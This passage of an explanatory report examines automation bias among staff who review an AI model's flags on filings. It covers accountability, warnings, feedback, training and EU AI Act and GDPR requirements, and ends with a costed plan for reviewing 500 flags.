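The extra filings can backfire if reviewers learn to recognise them. If every unmarked filing turns out to be sound, reviewers will soon skim all unmarked filings, including the masked flags. Adding a few cases with known problems to the unmarked filings gives reviewers a reason to keep reading. The agency must leave these cases out when it estimates the model's recall.

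### Who answers for the decision

In a sequel to their experiment with students in a simulated cockpit, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias (*Accountability and Automation Bias*, 2000). Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias, perhaps because they checked more.

Telling people they are responsible seems to do much less. Mosier and colleagues' attempt to make airline pilots more accountable had no significant effect. In *Check the box!*, an experiment by Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those told that the decision was their responsibility checked the AI's recommendations no more than those given general information. An official probably learns little from such a reminder, because her name is already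 on the file, but she may change her habits if she knows that a colleague will pick five of her decisions next month and ask her to explain them.

These checks should cover both referrals and dismissals, since a reviewer could otherwise protect herself by always making the choice that nobody questions. The form should also require equal effort for either decision. Writing two sentences on what she checked would take perhaps five minutes per flag, or about 42 hours for 500 flags. The manager has to read some of these explanations, because a reviewer can fall into writing the same two sentences each time.

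The way reviewers are paid can undo these measures. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes an experiment on estimating Airbnb prices in which performance pay and competition for a prize each made people work harder and rely more on an algorithm's advice. Relying more on advice helps people who were ignoring good advice, as some tax and customs officials seem to, but it could lead reviewers who already uphold too many false flags to uphold even more. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found from a lender's records that loan officers added more to profits, beyond the AI's recommendations, when they collected and used information that the records lacked. They added less when their interests conflicted with the company's.

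One named person should be responsible at each stage, because the pairs in Skitka's simulator made as many errors as people working alone. The next person to handle the case, such as an examiner, should form a view before reading the first reviewer's reasons.

### Warnings, feedback and training

The easiest remedy is to warn reviewers that the model makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments with 616 people, none of them recruited as experts. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or more light cells. They saw an AI's suggestion for each of 60 samples. The suggestion was wrong for ten of these, all of which had the same mix of cells. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

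The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. (The figures for the second experiment average two versions of the task.)

| Experiment | What participants were told | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% of suggestions are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| First | 80% of suggestions are correct | 20% | 13% |
| First | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
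| Second | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | Same warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, warnings roughly halved the errors people made with the AI. The third experiment repeated the second and added a group that worked without the AI. This time, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Across the second and third experiments combined, the error rate was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. A warning probably helps a little, but the warned participants in the third experiment still made eight times as many errors as the group without the AI.

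Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy. Their evidence is weak, since the gap between 13% and 20% could easily be due to chance. The claim that warnings stop people from adopting the AI's errors is also weaker than it looks. In the third experiment, after the AI was switched off, the unwarned group did significantly worse than the unaided group, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

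The experiments provide little evidence about the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. The samples were easy enough that participants got nearly all the others right whatever they had been told, so they could ignore good advice without making more mistakes. Reviewers of filings do need good advice, and if an agency tells them only that 72% of flags are wrong, they may dismiss more of the correct ones. The agency should also tell them that a flagged filing is fourteen times as likely as the average filing to contain a serious problem.

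The hiring experiment in *Check the box!* also gives limited support for warnings. Participants who were told about possible system errors checked the AI's recommendations more and thought more highly of their own decisions. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. However, careful people may both check more and choose better, so this doesn't show that the warning improved anyone's choices.

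Reviewers learn more from feedback on their own results than from a general warning. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises another experiment, in which the share of managers who delegated hiring decisions to an algorithm rose from 34% to 50% when they received feedback on their own hiring performance. Overconfidence had made them reluctant to delegate. Similarly, a reviewer may not know that she dismisses a quarter of correct flags. To tell her, the agency has to examine some of the filings she dismissed.

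Training can let reviewers see the model fail before they use it at work. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early on were less inclined to follow its advice later. They also warn that seeing early failures can make people too reluctant to use the AI. The practice cases should therefore reflect the model's real record. Of 25 flagged filings, 7 should contain a problem and 18 should be sound, and the trainee should learn the answer after each one. The sound filings should include the kinds that the model most often flags wrongly, so that she learns which flags to doubt.

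### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider (the organisation that develops the system) must enable the people who oversee it to remain aware of a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports that this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, and that the Act's drafting history doesn't explain why it names only this one.

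Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 of the EU AI Act places the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) controls workload, training and staffing, which also affect the bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read the two articles together, so that deployers must also make their staff aware of the bias. An agency that builds a model for its own use would normally be both provider and deployer, so it could not pass the duty to anyone else.

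Enforcement is also difficult, because a single bad decision can't prove that a reviewer was biased, and often nobody knows the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who might look at how long reviewers spent on each decision. They say that testing each oversight arrangement could be a "gold standard" but doubt that lawmakers will require such costly tests. An agency that masks some of its flags would have this kind of test evidence anyway.

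Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that a law that names only over-reliance may encourage the opposite error. A provider could protect itself by designing a system that keeps casting doubt on its own output. Deployers and the people affected would then be worse off when overseers rejected good advice. To avoid this, they want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on human-AI interaction as a whole, including research on algorithm aversion.

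Most of these reviews probably fall outside Article 14. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act do not include choosing which investment advisers to examine, or an accounting firm's screening of a client's ledger. Under recital 59, systems for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. Recital 58 also excludes systems that EU law provides for to detect fraud in financial services. Annex III does include deciding who receives public benefits, so a system like the Dutch childcare benefits model would be covered. A tax authority's use of a model in criminal investigations could also be covered.

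Even a system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules. Under Article 6(3), the provider may decide for itself that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a tool meant only to support a decision can still sway it through automation bias, and that no authority checks the provider's assessment beforehand.

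The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on Annex III systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so an agency should also check the version in force before planning around either date.

Data protection law may matter more to a tax authority. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the final decision was decisively based on the score, even though a person formally made it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. National law can authorise such decisions if it provides safeguards.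 Without such authorisation, a tax authority that upholds nearly every flag on individuals' returns may find it hard to show that its officials are making the decisions.

The US SEC addresses the same concern with its stated rule that a model's output can't be the sole basis for an enforcement action. The rule governs what evidence an action needs, but it doesn't cover how a manager should run the review beforehand.

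### A review plan for the 500 flags

Suppose the example agency has ten reviewers and keeps its threshold at 500 flags. It randomly chooses 100 of the flags to mask and leaves 400 visible, then adds 300 unflagged filings drawn at random from the other 9,500. Each reviewer receives 40 filings with visible flags and 40 unmarked ones, of which 10 have masked flags. The reviewers know that some flags are hidden, but not which ones.

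A visible flag comes with the figure or passage that triggered it, a link to the document that could confirm or refute it, and a list of the information the model was not given. For every filing, the reviewer records her decision and two sentences on what she checked. If the filing had a masked flag, the system then reveals the flag and its reasons, and she can change her decision before anyone acts on it.

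| Task | Reviewers' hours |
|---|---|
| Reading 400 filings with visible flags, one hour each | 400 |
| Reading 100 filings with masked flags, plus 15 minutes each to reconsider | 125 |
| Reading 300 unflagged filings, one hour each | 300 |
| Writing reasons for 800 decisions, five minutes each | 67 |
| Blind second reading of 40 filings | 40 |
| Training and feedback, six hours per reviewer | 60 |
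| Total | 992 |

This is about twice the 500 hours that reading the flagged filings alone would take. The unflagged sample accounts for most of the increase.

If reviewers behave as they did in the test, and revealing a masked flag has the same effect as showing it from the start, they will refer about 105 of the 140 flagged problems and 119 of the 360 sound filings that were flagged. The unflagged sample should contain about two problems. If reviewers find one of them and wrongly refer 8% of the sound filings, the sample will add 25 referrals, for a total of 249. The agency should also examine 30 randomly chosen flagged filings that reviewers dismissed, which brings the number of examinations to about 280. Most of the firms that submitted those 30 filings will have done nothing wrong, so examiners should start with records that the agency already holds.

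The agency should decide in advance how it will respond to the results:

- If reviewers uphold many more sound filings when the flag is visible, it should look at the reasons shown with those flags and remove the kinds that nobody can check.
- If the 30 dismissed filings contain more than about four problems, reviewers are probably dismissing at least as many correct flags as in the test. They need to see those cases, and the manager should check whether workload or the referral form is discouraging them. With a sample this small, the agency should combine several rounds before judging any one reviewer.
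- If the unflagged sample contains five or more problems, the model is probably missing more than the expected 60, since chance alone would produce such a result only about 4% of the time. The agency should find out what those filings have in common before it retrains the model.
- If reviewers hardly ever change their minds after a masked flag is revealed, they may be ignoring the model. The examinations will show whether they were right to.

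An agency with only 500 hours could raise the threshold so that it produces 250 flags, and halve every other part of the plan. At that threshold, with the same reviewers, it would make about 30 fewer good referrals and about 70 fewer bad ones from flagged filings. It would have to repeat the plan several times to learn as much about its reviewers.
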